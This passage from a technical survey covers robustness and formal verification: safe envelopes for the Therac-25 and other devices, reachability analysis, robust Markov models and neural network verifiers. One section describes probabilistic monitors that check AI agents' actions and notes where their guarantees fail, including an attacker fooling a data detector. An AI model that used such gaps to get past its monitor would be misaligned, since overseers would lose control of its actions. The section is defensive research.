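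Making a model deterministic can take exponential time, although this caused little trouble in the rover study. A weakest assumption can also be useless in practice. Giannakopoulou and colleagues mention that it might require the environment to hold a lock forever, which would keep the component safe only by preventing it from doing its work. When the assumption is reasonable, engineers can use it as a runtime monitor that warns them if the environment violates it.

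*Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) applies the idea to systems that perceive their surroundings through a neural network. The method first checks the rest of the system with perfect perception, which exposes faults unrelated to the network. It then computes the weakest assumption about the network's outputs that keeps the rest of the system safe. If the network meets that assumption, the whole system is safe. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) also verifies such systems part by part.

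### The safe envelope

A weakest assumption treats all environments alike, but engineers often expect one particular environment and want to know which departures from it are harmless. Zhang, Garlan and Kang (2020), in *A Behavioral Notion of Robustness for Software Systems*, defined robustness as the largest set of extra action sequences that the environment can produce without causing a violation. *On tolerance of discrete systems with respect to transition perturbations* (2021) described departures as changes to the environment's transitions, and Meira-Góes and colleagues developed that approach. A changed transition identifies the point where something unexpected happens, for example in a nurse's routine.

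A deviation d is a set of transitions to add to E, each of which connects existing states and uses an existing action. Adding d to E gives a deviated environment E_d, and d is safe if E_d ∥ M satisfies P. Deleting transitions needs no analysis because it only removes possible runs, so it cannot create a violation of a safety property.

Two deviations that are each safe alone can be unsafe together. In a toy example from the paper, the environment starts in state 1, and action *a* takes it to state 2. It cannot reach state 3 because the controller blocks the only action that leads there. P allows *a* to occur at most twice. Adding an *a*-transition from 2 to 3 is safe because *a* then occurs at most twice. Adding one from 3 to 2 is also safe because the environment still cannot reach state 3. With both transitions, the environment can move between 2 and 3 indefinitely, so *a* can occur more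 than twice.

There may therefore be no single largest safe deviation. The safe envelope, Δ, is the set of all *maximal* safe deviations, meaning those not contained in any larger safe deviation. The toy example has three. To show that a changed environment is safe, engineers must find one member of Δ that contains all of its added transitions. It is not enough for each transition to appear in some member.

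Engineers can constrain the environment to exclude deviations that are physically impossible or of no interest. For the Therac-25, the constraint was that the nurse fires the beam at most once. The constraint applies only to the model of the nurse, so it excludes a deviation that would let the nurse fire a second time, even if the machine would have blocked that firing. The analysis does not check whether the property holds under excluded deviations.

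The brute-force way to compute Δ is to model-check every set of transitions that could be added. An environment with n states and k actions has k·n² possible transitions. With 5 states and 9 actions, the sizes reported for the Therac models, that makes 225. Nearly all of them are missing from E, so there are more than 2²⁰⁰ sets to check. Meira-Góes and colleagues instead reduce the problem to controller synthesis, which means computing a controller that keeps a system out of bad states:

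1. Add every possible transition to E at once and compose the result with M and P. The combined model contains every run that any deviation could produce.
2. Imagine a supervisor who can switch off added transitions but not original ones. Remove every state in which P has failed. Then remove every state from which an original transition leads to a removed state, and repeat until nothing changes. From any remaining state, the supervisor can prevent a violation.
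3. Choose a group of the remaining states that no original transition leaves, and switch off every added transition that leaves it. The same environment transition can occur at many places in the combined model, because the machine may be in different states at the time. If it leaves the group at any of these places, the supervisor must switch it off everywhere.
4. The transitions still switched on form a safe deviation. Repeat this for every other group of states and keep only the maximal results.

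The method is faster than brute force in practice, but its worst case is still exponential because the number of groups can be. Much of the speedup comes from skipping groups whose states are not connected to one another, which loses no results. Without this shortcut, the program failed to finish within five minutes on every case study. With it, each took less than five seconds on a laptop.

### Comparing the Therac-25 with its predecessor

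The earlier Therac-20 had hardware interlocks that prevented an X-ray from firing until the flattener was in place. The designers of the Therac-25 left them out because of their cost. Ordinary model checking does not reveal this difference in safety, because the models of both machines satisfy P when the nurse follows the expected steps.

One machine is at least as robust as another if each deviation in the other machine's envelope fits inside a deviation in its own. By this definition, the Therac-25 model is strictly less robust than the Therac-20 model. Both tolerate a nurse who repeatedly presses enter or the "up" arrow after choosing a mode. Only the Therac-20 tolerates a nurse who types "e", perhaps presses enter, goes back with the "up" arrow and types "x". On the Therac-25, the nurse can then press enter and fire before the flattener has rotated into place, so the patient receives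 an unflattened X-ray. This fault is a race condition, meaning that the outcome depends on which of two events happens first. It caused real overdoses, some of them fatal.

The comparison also led to a repair. The researchers changed the terminal so that, after the "beam ready" message, it ignores all keystrokes until the turntable is in position. The repaired model is exactly as robust as the Therac-20 model, and it needs no extra hardware.

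The researchers knew about the accidents when they built these models. Their method finds the flaw in a model that includes the "up" arrow and the turntable's delay, but the original designers might have left out either. The details also vary between models. In the version by Zhang, Garlan and Kang, the dangerous correction is in the opposite direction. The operator selects X-rays by mistake, changes to electrons and fires while the machine is still switching modes, so it delivers an X-ray beam after the protective spreader has moved away.

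### Other case studies

Meira-Góes and colleagues also applied their program to a voting machine, the Oyster card used on public transport in the United Kingdom, and a pump that lets patients give themselves pain medicine. The times in the table include the shortcut.

| Model | Environment states | Controller states | Maximal safe deviations | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Therac-25, original | 5 | 21 | 4 | 4.9 s |
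| Therac-25, repaired | 5 | 19 | 4 | 0.9 s |
| Therac-20 | 5 | 11 | 4 | 0.6 s |
| Voting machine | 7 | 13 | 1 | 0.4–0.5 s |
| Oyster card | 4 | 17 | 1 | 0.5 s |
| Pain-medicine pump | 11 | 105 | 1 | 1.9 s |

The voting machine is vulnerable if a voter leaves the booth without confirming, because a corrupt official can then enter, press "back" and change the vote. This happened in a case of election fraud in the United States. A strict safety property requires that the official never selects, votes or confirms, while a weaker one requires only that the official never confirms. The machine tolerates the same deviations under both properties, although one would expect it to tolerate more under the weaker one, because whenever the official can confirm a vote, the official can also change it first. Requiring the voter's password again at confirmation would remove one point of failure and let the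 machine tolerate more deviations under the weaker property than under the strict one.

For the Oyster card, the property was that nobody starts a journey with one card and ends it with another. The system tolerated no deviations, so its only maximal deviation is the one that adds nothing to the expected environment. For the pump, the property was that it gives no medicine after a power failure. This property still held if a nurse changed the settings before treatment or switched the pump off early, but not if someone unplugged it unexpectedly.

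These results are useful to a designer, but none of the models has more than 11 environment states. The running times are therefore weak evidence of how long the analysis would take on systems with thousands.

### The smallest deviation that breaks a learned controller

Engineers often train controllers for robots and vehicles by reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error in a simulator. The real world never matches the simulator exactly, and nobody can write down the network's behaviour as a short list of transitions. Zhang, Kapoor and colleagues therefore define a deviation as a change in numerical parameters, such as how strongly a car responds to its steering (*Tolerance of Reinforcement Learning Controllers against Deviations in Cyber Physical Systems*, 2024).

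Ideally, engineers would compute the largest set of parameter values for which no run violates the requirement. Zhang, Kapoor and colleagues consider this intractable for such controllers, so they search for the smallest parameter change that causes a violation. They argue that small changes are more likely to occur and that the violations they cause should be fixed first.

Each run receives a score for how far it stays from violating the requirement. If a car must keep within 2 m of the centre line and strays at most 1.5 m, its score is 0.5, and a negative score means a violation. An outer search proposes parameter changes, and for each proposal an inner search looks for the run with the lowest score. The outer search uses these scores to look for violations closer to the original parameters.

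The worst score alone may not show which direction of environmental change to search. For a simulated car, two changes of similar size (0.190 and 0.184 on a normalised scale) gave similar worst scores (0.130 and 0.125). But the worst run after the larger change was less similar to the original worst run (0.900 against 0.995). The researchers took this as a sign that the controller was starting to lose control of the car, and their improved search favours directions in which the worst run changes more.

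The method was tested on six simulated systems, with a budget of 10,000 simulations per run. An existing tool that searched for parameters and runs together found no violation in one system and could not represent the parameters of another. In each of the other four, the two-level search found smaller violating changes than this tool did. With the similarity measure added, the search found even smaller changes in four of the six systems but larger ones in the other two. The smallest violating change for a simulated lunar lander was only 0.020.

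A violation at distance 0.020 shows that the controller does not tolerate every change of that size. Smaller changes may also be unsafe, because the search may have missed a closer violation. The reported distance is therefore an upper limit on the controller's tolerance, whereas a safe envelope comes with a proof that the property holds for every change inside it. The distance also depends on how the engineers scale the parameters. For instance, doubling the weight given to friction could change which violation is closest.

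*A Framework to Measure the Robustness of Programs in the Unpredictable Environment* (Castiglioni, Loreti and Tini, 2023) measures how much a disturbance changes the probabilities of a system's behaviours. For example, a drone's program is *reliable* if a gust barely moves the drone from its path, and *adaptable* if the drone returns to its path within a set time. However, the framework does not identify every environment in which a safety property holds.

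### Deviations that the model cannot express

The transitions in a safe envelope use only states and actions already in the environment model. Missing states and missing actions cause different problems.

A model of the environment can keep track of past events only through its states. Suppose a machine can safely handle two presses of a key but not three. If the model of the nurse has no states for counting presses, a transition that permits a second press may permit any number of them, and the analysis will reject that transition. The envelope then excludes the harmless second press and is too cautious. Meira-Góes and colleagues leave adding states to future work. Weakest assumptions do not have this limitation, because they cover environments with any number of states.

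An action missing from the model is more dangerous, and neither method can compensate for it. The researchers found the danger of unplugging the pump only because the expected routine ended with the nurse unplugging it, so the model included that action. If they had assumed a permanent power supply, the envelope would have contained no deviation involving a loss of power, and an engineer reading it could not have told that one was missing. The search for the smallest violating change has the same limitation, since it can vary only the parameters that somebody chose to include.

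## Unknown parameters, disturbances and probabilities

A finite model can list the keys a nurse might press, but many unknowns are quantities. The force of wind on a drone changes over time, and engineers may know only a range for the rate at which a valve sticks. The worst case depends heavily on whether such unknowns can vary separately.

### A disturbance as an opponent

Suppose a two-wheeled robot must keep its tilt within 10 degrees of upright. In each time step, gravity doubles the tilt, the motor changes it by up to 4 degrees and a gust changes it by up to 1 degree. If x is the tilt, u the motor's correction and w the gust, the next tilt is

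*x′ = 2x + u + w.*

Engineers can work backwards from the requirement. To survive one step, the robot's tilt must be at most 9 degrees before the gust, which can add 1 degree. The motor can remove 4 degrees, so the doubled tilt can be at most 13 degrees and the starting tilt at most 6.5. To survive two steps, the robot must be within 6.5 degrees after the first, and the same calculation gives a starting limit of 4.75. The limits for three and four steps are about 3.88 and 3.44, and later limits approach 3. At 3 degrees, doubling gives 6, the motor reduces this to 2 and the worst gust brings it back to 3, so the robot can stay upright forever.

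The same recursion works for other systems. Let K₀ be the set of states that meet the requirement. Then

*Kₙ₊₁ = all states in K₀ from which some control u keeps the next state in Kₙ for every disturbance w.*

In *On the Minimax Reachability of Target Sets and Target Tubes*, Bertsekas and Rhodes (1971) derived a recursion of this kind by treating "Nature" as an active adversary. The controller and Nature move in turn, and each knows all the earlier moves. This model also suits disturbances without intentions, such as wind, because a guarantee that covers every gust must cover the gusts a hostile opponent would choose. The recursion also yields a controller, which at each step applies any u that meets the condition.

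Trodden, Maestre and Ishii (2025), in *On the Limits of Robust Control Under Adversarial Disturbances*, ask how large a disturbance must be before no controller can keep a system safe. For the robot, no controller works if gusts can exceed 2 degrees. The limits in the recursion then shrink until the safe range is narrower than the range of gusts, so no correction leaves enough room on both sides. If the robot could measure each gust before correcting its tilt, it could withstand gusts of up to 4 degrees. For linear systems with many variables, Trodden and colleagues derive formulas for a disturbance size above which no controller works, though smaller disturbances may also be too large. The critical size depends mainly on how fast deviations grow in unstable systems, while the shape of the permitted region matters more in stable ones. The results also apply to attacks, since false data in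 a control signal acts as a disturbance. If an attacker can inject enough false data, the operator cannot keep the system safe even after detecting the attack.

When a system has finitely many states, the recursion must stop, because each step either removes a state or changes nothing. *Real-Time Synthesis of Robust Controlled Invariant Sets for Monotone Systems* (2026) proves, for one class of such systems, that the final set is the largest a controller can keep safe. The robot's tilt is continuous, so the limits approach 3 degrees without reaching it, and stopping the calculation early would be dangerous. After four steps the limit is 3.44 degrees, but the worst gusts would push a robot that starts at 3.4 degrees past 10 on the fifth step.

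### Continuous time and the cost of extra variables

In continuous time, a differential equation replaces the recursion. Let ℓ(x) be the distance from state x to the unsafe set, with a negative sign inside that set. Let V(x,t) be the smallest value of ℓ that the system reaches between time t and the final time T if the controller and the disturbance both play as well as possible. Under standard conditions, V solves a form of the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs equation:

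*min { ∂V/∂t + maxᵤ min_d ∇V·f(x,u,d), ℓ(x) − V } = 0, with V(x,T) = ℓ(x).*

Here f is the rate at which the state changes, u is the control and d is the disturbance. The "max min" term represents a single move in the game, in which the controller raises V and the disturbance lowers it, each as fast as it can. The term ℓ(x) − V keeps V from exceeding the current distance, so a system that enters the unsafe set and leaves again still counts as unsafe.

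The states where V is zero or less form the *backward reachable tube*. *Estimation-Aware Reachability* (2026) defines it as the states from which the disturbance can force the system into the target set within the time horizon, despite the controller's best effort. From every other state, the controller can keep the system safe throughout that horizon. Bansal, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, give the example of two aircraft that must stay at least five miles apart horizontally, where one aircraft is the system and the other is the disturbance.

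The disturbance can depend on the controller's present input but not on its future inputs. Bansal and colleagues explain that among all possible winds, one will happen to be the worst for whatever the controller does, even though real wind does not respond to the controls.

Programs traditionally solve the equation on a grid of states, and the grid grows exponentially with the number of variables. With 100 points per variable, a system with two variables needs 10,000 points, six variables need a trillion and ten need 10²⁰. Some systems split into smaller parts that a program can solve separately without loss of accuracy. Bansal and colleagues report exact results of this kind for drone models with six and ten variables.

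When an exact split is impossible, engineers can drop a variable and treat it as another disturbance. For example, they might calculate where a drone is safe without tracking its tilt, by assuming the tilt could take any permitted value at any moment. Because a real drone can't change its tilt instantly, this over-approximates the unsafe region. The guarantee remains sound, but the method may reject some safe states.

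Neural networks can approximate V for much larger systems, but the resulting tube is an estimate and does not prove safety. The network is trained on sampled states and times to reduce how far it violates the equation there. Li, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit DeepReach Without Implicit Differentiation*, tried this on pursuit games with 2, 10 and 50 variables. With two variables, the volume of the learned tube differed from a grid solution by 0.11%. The larger games had no grid solution for comparison, so the researchers simulated 2,048 random starting states in each. Of the states that the network classed as safe, 99.1% stayed safe with 10 variables and 96.4% with 50. The true failure rates could be higher, because the simulated opponent used the same learned network and may not have found the most damaging moves.

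For linear feedback systems, control engineers often use the *structured singular value*, which measures how small a change in the uncertain parts could make the system unstable. A high value means a small change is enough. The calculation is "structured" because it tracks where each uncertainty enters, so an uncertain mass and an uncertain motor strength can each affect only their own part of the system. Without this structure, the analysis would include changes that no mass or motor could produce and understate how much uncertainty the system tolerates. The exact value is hard to compute in general, so engineers calculate upper and lower bounds and base the guarantee on the upper one.

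### Intervals in place of probabilities

An interval Markov decision process is a robust Markov decision process that gives each transition probability its own range. The worst-case value of a state s follows from the *robust Bellman recursion*:

*V(s) = maxₐ min_P [ r(s,a) + γ · Σ P(s′)·V(s′) ].*

The decision maker picks an action a, and the opponent picks transition probabilities P from the set allowed for that state and action. The reward is r, and γ is a number below 1 that discounts later rewards. A computer can find V by starting from any guess and applying the recursion repeatedly. *Policy Gradient for Rectangular Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2023) explains that each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so the values converge to a unique solution.

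To bound the probability of failure, engineers drop the reward and the discount, set V to 1 in failed states, and swap "max" and "min", since the decision maker now wants a low value. Suppose a machine's next state has three possibilities:

| Next state | Allowed probability | Chance of eventual failure from there |
|---|---|---|
| Failed | 0.01–0.05 | 1 |
| Degraded | 0.10–0.30 | 0.20 |
| Normal | 0.60–0.90 | 0.02 |

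The opponent must give each state at least its minimum probability, and these minimums add up to 0.71. It assigns the remaining 0.29 to the worst states first, so "failed" and "degraded" reach their maximums of 0.05 and 0.30, and "normal" gets the remaining 0.65. The worst-case probability of failure is 0.05 × 1 + 0.30 × 0.20 + 0.65 × 0.02 = 0.123. Because this procedure is simple, interval models take little computation to solve.

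### When one unknown appears twice

The procedure lets the opponent choose again at every state, which can be unrealistic. For example, suppose a valve obeys every command with the same unknown probability p, between 0.1 and 0.9. A tank overflows if the valve obeys the controller's command to open and then ignores its command to close, which has probability p(1−p). This probability is highest at p = 0.5, where it is 0.25, and is only 0.09 at either end of the range.

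An interval model stores a separate range for each step. The opponent can therefore set p to 0.9 when the valve should open and to 0.1 when it should close, which gives an overflow probability of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. This bound is sound but more than three times the true worst case. If the requirement allowed an overflow probability of 0.3, the valve would meet it, but the bound from the interval model would be too high to prove it.

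On a plot with one step's probability on each axis, the real possibilities lie on the diagonal, where the two are equal, but the interval model allows the whole square. Researchers call a set of transition probabilities *rectangular* if the opponent can freely combine its choices at different places. *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* (2026) distinguishes two versions. Under (s,a)-rectangularity, the opponent chooses independently for every state-action pair. Under s-rectangularity, it chooses independently for every state, but its choices for different actions in that state may depend on each other.

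The recursion relies on rectangularity because it finds the worst probabilities at each state separately and assumes that they can all occur together. When states share an unknown, its worst value for one state may rule out its worst value for another. According to *Policy Gradient for Rectangular Robust Markov Decision Processes*, an optimal policy can be computed in polynomial time if the set is rectangular and also convex, which means that it contains every mixture of its members. Without rectangularity, the guarantees are less conservative but harder to compute.

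Sometimes the separate choices are realistic. If p could move anywhere in its range between the two commands, perhaps because the valve heats up, 0.81 would be the true worst case.

Parametric Markov chains write probabilities as formulas, such as p and 1−p, so probabilities that depend on the same parameter stay linked. A method called parameter lifting, described in *Parameter Synthesis for Markov Models* (2016), gives each state its own copy of every parameter, which removes the link between states but keeps it within each state. The highest failure probability in this relaxed model is at least as high as in the original, so if the relaxed model meets the requirement, the original does too. A later paper, *Parameter Synthesis for Markov Models* (2019), explains why the relaxed model is easier to solve. Each copy affects only one state, so its worst value can be found by looking at that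 state alone, and that value lies at one end of the parameter's range.

If the bound is too loose, the program can tighten it by branch and bound, dividing the range of p into pieces. Within a piece, the two copies of p can differ only slightly. For the valve, the highest bound over all the pieces falls like this:

| Equal pieces | Bound on overflow probability |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.81 |
| 2 | 0.45 |
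| 4 | 0.35 |
| 8 | 0.30 |
| 16 | 0.275 |

Eight pieces are enough to prove the requirement of 0.3. The amount of computation grows quickly with the number of unknowns, because halving the ranges of ten parameters already creates 1,024 pieces. In *Generalized Parameter Lifting*, Heck, Quatmann and colleagues (2025) extend the method to models it could not handle before. They also transform the model so that fewer steps share a parameter, which tightens the bounds.

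### Failures that may occur together

Ignoring the link between two unknown numbers produces a bound that may be too high, which is safe, but ignoring the link between two random events can produce a probability that is too low. Suppose two detectors each miss 1% of dangerous objects, and an accident requires both to miss the same object. If the misses are independent, this happens for 0.01% of objects. But if both detectors fail in the same fog, they may miss the same objects, which makes the joint rate 1%. The individual rates alone cannot rule this out, and adding a third detector with the same miss rate would not improve the worst case.

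The worst form of dependence varies with the design. Suppose a system has two detectors that each miss 1% of the time, and it fails when either one misses. Its failure rate is highest, at 2%, when the misses never coincide, compared with 1.99% when they are independent and 1% when they always coincide. Engineers therefore cannot find the worst case simply by assuming that all failures occur together.

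Testing the detectors on the same objects can narrow the range. If engineers establish that the second detector misses at most a fifth of the objects the first misses, the joint miss rate is at most 0.2%.

### Bounding the risk of an AI agent's actions

The same problem arises with AI agents, which use language models to carry out tasks by reading files, running commands and sending messages. A monitor can check each action against a security policy before the agent performs it, but many of the facts it needs are uncertain, such as whether a file contains personal data. A common solution is to treat each fact as true if its estimated probability exceeds a threshold, but this discards information. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) describes two messages with probabilities of 0.45 and 0.25 of revealing a company's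 secrets. With a threshold of 0.5, the monitor treats both as harmless, although the chance that at least one reveals a secret could be as high as 0.70.

Their method instead computes an upper bound on the probability that an action violates the policy, whatever the correlations between the uncertain facts. In one example, an agent redacts file A, merges the result with file B and sends the merged file to an outside company. File A is sensitive with probability 0.9, file B is sensitive with probability 0.2, and the redaction tool fails with probability 0.1. The calculation has two steps:

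1. The redacted copy is sensitive only if file A is sensitive and the redaction fails. The probability is highest if every failure occurs on a sensitive file, which gives 0.1.
2. The merged file is sensitive if either the redacted copy or file B is. The probability is highest if the two are never sensitive together, which gives 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3.

Under independence, the answer would be 27.2%. If company policy blocked any action with a risk of 30% or more, a monitor that assumed independence would allow the file to be sent. The error can be much larger when an agent repeats a step. If a redaction tool misses a name once, it will probably miss it again on a second pass. The true risk then remains p, while a calculation that assumes independence gives p².

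An exact calculation has to consider every combination of true and false facts, and each new fact doubles the number of combinations. Solko-Breslin and colleagues therefore use an over-approximation that keeps only the probability of each fact and of each pair of facts. It searches all tables of these probabilities that pass certain consistency checks. These include the tables for every real distribution but also some that match no real distribution, so the answer can be too high but never too low. The search is a semidefinite program, a type of optimisation problem solvable in polynomial time.

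The experiments used 197 sequences of shell commands from the InterCode benchmark and 377 agent runs from the ATBench benchmark. They compared the method with three alternatives at risk limits of 20%, 50% and 80%. One alternative, Praline, also allows for correlations but uses a slower search. In the table, an action is "risky" if its exact worst-case probability of a violation exceeds the limit.

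| Method | Risky actions blocked, InterCode | Blocks justified, InterCode | Risky actions blocked, ATBench | Blocks justified, ATBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New method | 100% | 100% | 100% | 98–100% |
| Praline | 100% | 97–98% | 100% | over 99% |
| Random sampling, assuming independence | 60–70% | 100% | 79–92% | 100% |
| A separate threshold for each fact | 70–94% | 97–100% | 84–97% | 95–100% |

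The new method averaged 0.2 seconds on InterCode and 0.3 on ATBench, while Praline averaged 1.0 and 7.2. On a third set of tasks, about leaks from cryptographic software, the new method was slower, taking 1.9 seconds compared with Praline's 0.3.

These results are evidence that the approximation is tight and fast, but not that it prevents a given share of real leaks. The perfect score for blocking follows from the proof of soundness, since decisions were scored against the exact worst case. The researchers generated the probabilities for the two agent benchmarks at random. They also left out tasks with more than 12 input facts and rules, because the exact answer required too much computation.

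Assuming independence can also make a monitor too strict. In another InterCode test, the researchers specified that sensitive files tend to occur together and that redaction failures are independent. This clustering of sensitive files lowers the chance that a group contains any. With a 20% limit, only 61% of the independence-based monitor's blocks were justified, compared with 98% of the new method's.

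On long tasks, the bound can rise to 100% even when every individual risk is small. If an agent merges 100 files that each have a 1% chance of being sensitive, the worst-case probability that at least one is sensitive is 100%, compared with 63% if the risks were independent. The monitor also needs a rule for how each tool handles sensitive data, and nobody can write such rules in advance for every script that an agent may produce. Finally, the method assumes that attackers cannot change how often the tools fail, so the guarantee does not cover an attacker who can write text that fools the detector of personal data.

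### Checking the model against a new environment

Failure rates that engineers measure in one place may not hold in another. Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, combine a worst-case proof with a test of whether its model fits a new environment. They study systems in which a neural network estimates the state from camera images and a controller acts on the estimate. The method measures the network's errors from outside and does not analyse the network itself. It has three stages:

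1. Divide the possible states into tiles and record how often each estimate occurs in each tile. Put a confidence interval around each frequency to obtain an interval Markov decision process.
2. Use a model checker to find the lowest probability, 1 − β, with which any process inside those intervals meets the requirement.
3. Collect data in the new environment and calculate the probability, 1 − γ, that its true frequencies lie inside the intervals.

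With confidence 1 − γ, the system is guaranteed to meet the requirement in the new environment with probability at least 1 − β. Wider intervals lower the guaranteed probability of success but make the model more likely to cover the new environment.

The first test used a simulated vehicle that had to reach a waypoint within 100 steps without hitting a barrier. Random errors in its estimates of the waypoint's position stood in for a vision system. With 576 tiles and 200 estimates in each, the model checker guaranteed success with probability 0.69 from the farthest starting point and 0.84 from the nearest. These figures are cautious. In a later comparison, the guaranteed probability was only 0.58, but the vehicle succeeded in all 1,000 runs in each of four datasets from the original environment. In a separate experiment, halving the tile width from 1.0 to 0.5 raised the guaranteed probability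 from 0.036 to 0.9998, so a low bound may reflect a coarse model rather than a dangerous system.

The second test was a simulated car that must rock back and forth in a valley to gain enough speed to climb out. A neural network estimated its position from noisy images. The guaranteed probability of reaching the top within 200 steps was 0.9991 from each of two starting states. But in both states the car was already on the final slope and moving at or near its maximum speed, so the result gives little information about the harder task of getting out of the valley.

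To test the third stage, the researchers shifted the simulated vehicle's estimates in one direction. The validation score, 1 − γ, was between 0.65 and 0.78 for the four datasets from the original environment and zero for all ten shifted environments. However, these shifts were severe enough to cut the success rate to between 2.5% and 50.5%. The researchers excluded smaller shifts because they could not establish whether those environments were outside the model, so the experiment does not show whether the score would detect a moderate change.

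The score is also the median over all the tiles. Peper and colleagues chose the median because tiles with little data get very low scores even when the model fits. But with a median of 0.78, nearly half the tiles could score zero, including the ones beside the barrier. Their more conservative option, the lowest score of any tile, can still be too optimistic. The model covers the new environment only if every tile fits, and the probability of that cannot exceed the lowest score and may be far below it.

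## Verifying neural networks over a set of inputs

Peper and colleagues measured a vision network's errors from outside. A verifier can instead analyse the network's arithmetic, because a trained network is a very long but fixed formula. Its units, called neurons, form layers. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers from the layer before and applies a simple function to it. The most common function is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Training sets the weights, which are the network's parameters.

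For a network f, a set X of inputs and a set Y of allowed outputs, the claim to verify is:

*for every input x in X, the output f(x) lies in Y.*

For an image classifier, X might contain every image that differs only slightly from a particular photograph of a stop sign, and Y might contain every output in which "stop sign" has the highest score. For a network that advises pilots, X might be a range of positions and speeds, and Y might be the outputs that do not advise turning towards another aircraft.

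### A network with two neurons

The network y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) computes the absolute value of x, so y never exceeds 1 when x is between −1 and 1. Nobody can spot such identities in a network with millions of neurons, so verifiers compute bounds instead.

The simplest method is interval arithmetic. Each of the two neurons has an output between 0 and 1, so y is at most 2. Like the bound on the sticking valve, this bound is sound but too high, because x appears twice and the calculation allows it to be 1 in one neuron and −1 in the other.

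Linear relaxation bounds each ReLU by a linear function of x. For x between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) is at most (x + 1)/2, the line joining the two ends of its graph, and ReLU(−x) is at most (1 − x)/2. Adding the two bounds cancels x and gives y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) ≤ 1, which is the exact maximum.

The interval method works if the range is split at x = 0. When x is between 0 and 1, the second neuron outputs 0 and the first at most 1. When x is between −1 and 0, the reverse holds. The bound is 1 in both halves, so it is 1 overall.

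Some networks need both techniques. The highest value of y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1) on the same range is 0.5, at x = 0.5. An upper bound on y needs a line above the first neuron and a line below the second, because the second is subtracted. Any line a(2x − 1) with a between 0 and 1 stays below ReLU(2x − 1), so

*y ≤ (x + 1)/2 − a(2x − 1).*

The right-hand side equals 3a at x = −1 and 1 − a at x = 1. The best choice, a = 0.25, gives a bound of 0.75. After a split at x = 0, the first neuron outputs exactly x in the upper half, and a = 0.5 gives a bound of 0.5. In the lower half both neurons output 0.

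| Method | Bound for the first network | Bound for the second network |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 2 | 1 |
| Intervals, split at x = 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Linear relaxation | 1 | 0.75 |
| Linear relaxation, split at x = 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| True maximum | 1 | 0.5 |

### The general method

Bound propagation carries such bounds through a network layer by layer. The leading verifier, α,β-CROWN (alpha-beta-CROWN), does this with linear relaxations. The α part tunes the slopes of the lower lines, such as a in the example, to make the final bound as tight as possible. The β part makes the bounds account for earlier splits. Other verifiers enclose the possible values in geometric shapes such as zonotopes, which are many-sided bodies whose opposite faces are parallel.

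A typical verifier combines bound propagation with branch and bound and a search for counterexamples:

1. Search for a violation. A common technique, projected gradient descent, starts from a point in X and repeatedly makes the small change that moves the output fastest towards a violation. If a change leads outside X, the program moves back to the nearest point inside.
2. If the search fails, compute bounds on the output. If they lie within Y, the property holds.
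3. If the bounds are too loose, pick a neuron whose input could be positive or negative and treat the two cases separately. In one case the neuron passes its input on unchanged, and in the other it outputs 0. For networks with few inputs, dividing the range of an input often works better.
4. Compute new bounds for each case, discard the cases that satisfy the requirement and split the rest again.

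A failed search in step 1 does not prove the property, but steps 2 to 4 can. Once every ReLU neuron has a fixed sign, the network is a linear function, which a program can bound exactly. The method is therefore complete for ReLU networks if it uses exact arithmetic and has unlimited time. But n undecided neurons can produce 2ⁿ cases, and the problem is NP-complete.

### Results of the yearly competition

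The VNN-COMP contest tests these tools on standard hardware. Each instance consists of a network, a requirement and a time limit. Kaulen and colleagues report that the 2025 contest had 16 regular and 9 extended benchmarks, which are sets of instances. A benchmark entered the regular track if at least half of the participants voted for it. The scoring rules penalized wrong answers heavily. α,β-CROWN came first among seven ranked tools, ahead of NeuralSAT and PyRAT. It solved all 186 instances about ACAS Xu, a set of small networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, but only 64.5% of those about larger classifiers for CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs.

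*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) covers the next edition, held in July 2026, which had 13 tools and 24 regular benchmarks with 3,373 instances. α,β-CROWN won again, solving 3,164 instances, or 94%. The runner-up, Vibecheck, solved 3,108 without a penalty. Developers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool.

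The table gives the results of α,β-CROWN on some of the 2026 benchmarks. "Refuted" means that it found a counterexample.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Instances | Proved | Refuted | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeNLP (sentences) | 4,000 | 1,080 | 418 | 662 | 100% |
| ACAS Xu (aircraft) | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 100% |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 61.5% |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.7 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 80% |
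| CIFAR-100 (photographs) | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 80% |
| Tiny ImageNet (photographs) | 3.6 million | 200 | 139 | 38 | 88.5% |
| VGGNet-16 (photographs) | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 100% |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. VGGNet-16 is about 1,800 times as large as the largest vision transformer, yet α,β-CROWN solved all of its instances, some of which allow changes to only a single pixel. Transformers, the type of network behind language models, contain operations that are harder to enclose between straight lines than ReLU. The designers of the transformer benchmark cut the number of layers to two or three to make verification feasible. They also removed the instances that basic bound propagation could prove, as did the designers of the two photograph benchmarks in the middle of the table. The percentages therefore describe selected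 problems and do not estimate how often verification would succeed in practice.

The hardest part of verification is proving that no violation exists. SuperSimple, a deliberately simple entry, searched for counterexamples and then tried bound propagation without splitting. It found 1,007 violations, 85% as many as α,β-CROWN, but only 544 proofs, 27% as many.

Verification of small networks has become much faster. When researchers first posed the ACAS Xu questions in 2017, some took days to answer, and attempts to answer others never finished. In 2026, three tools answered all of them within a limit of 116 seconds per question.

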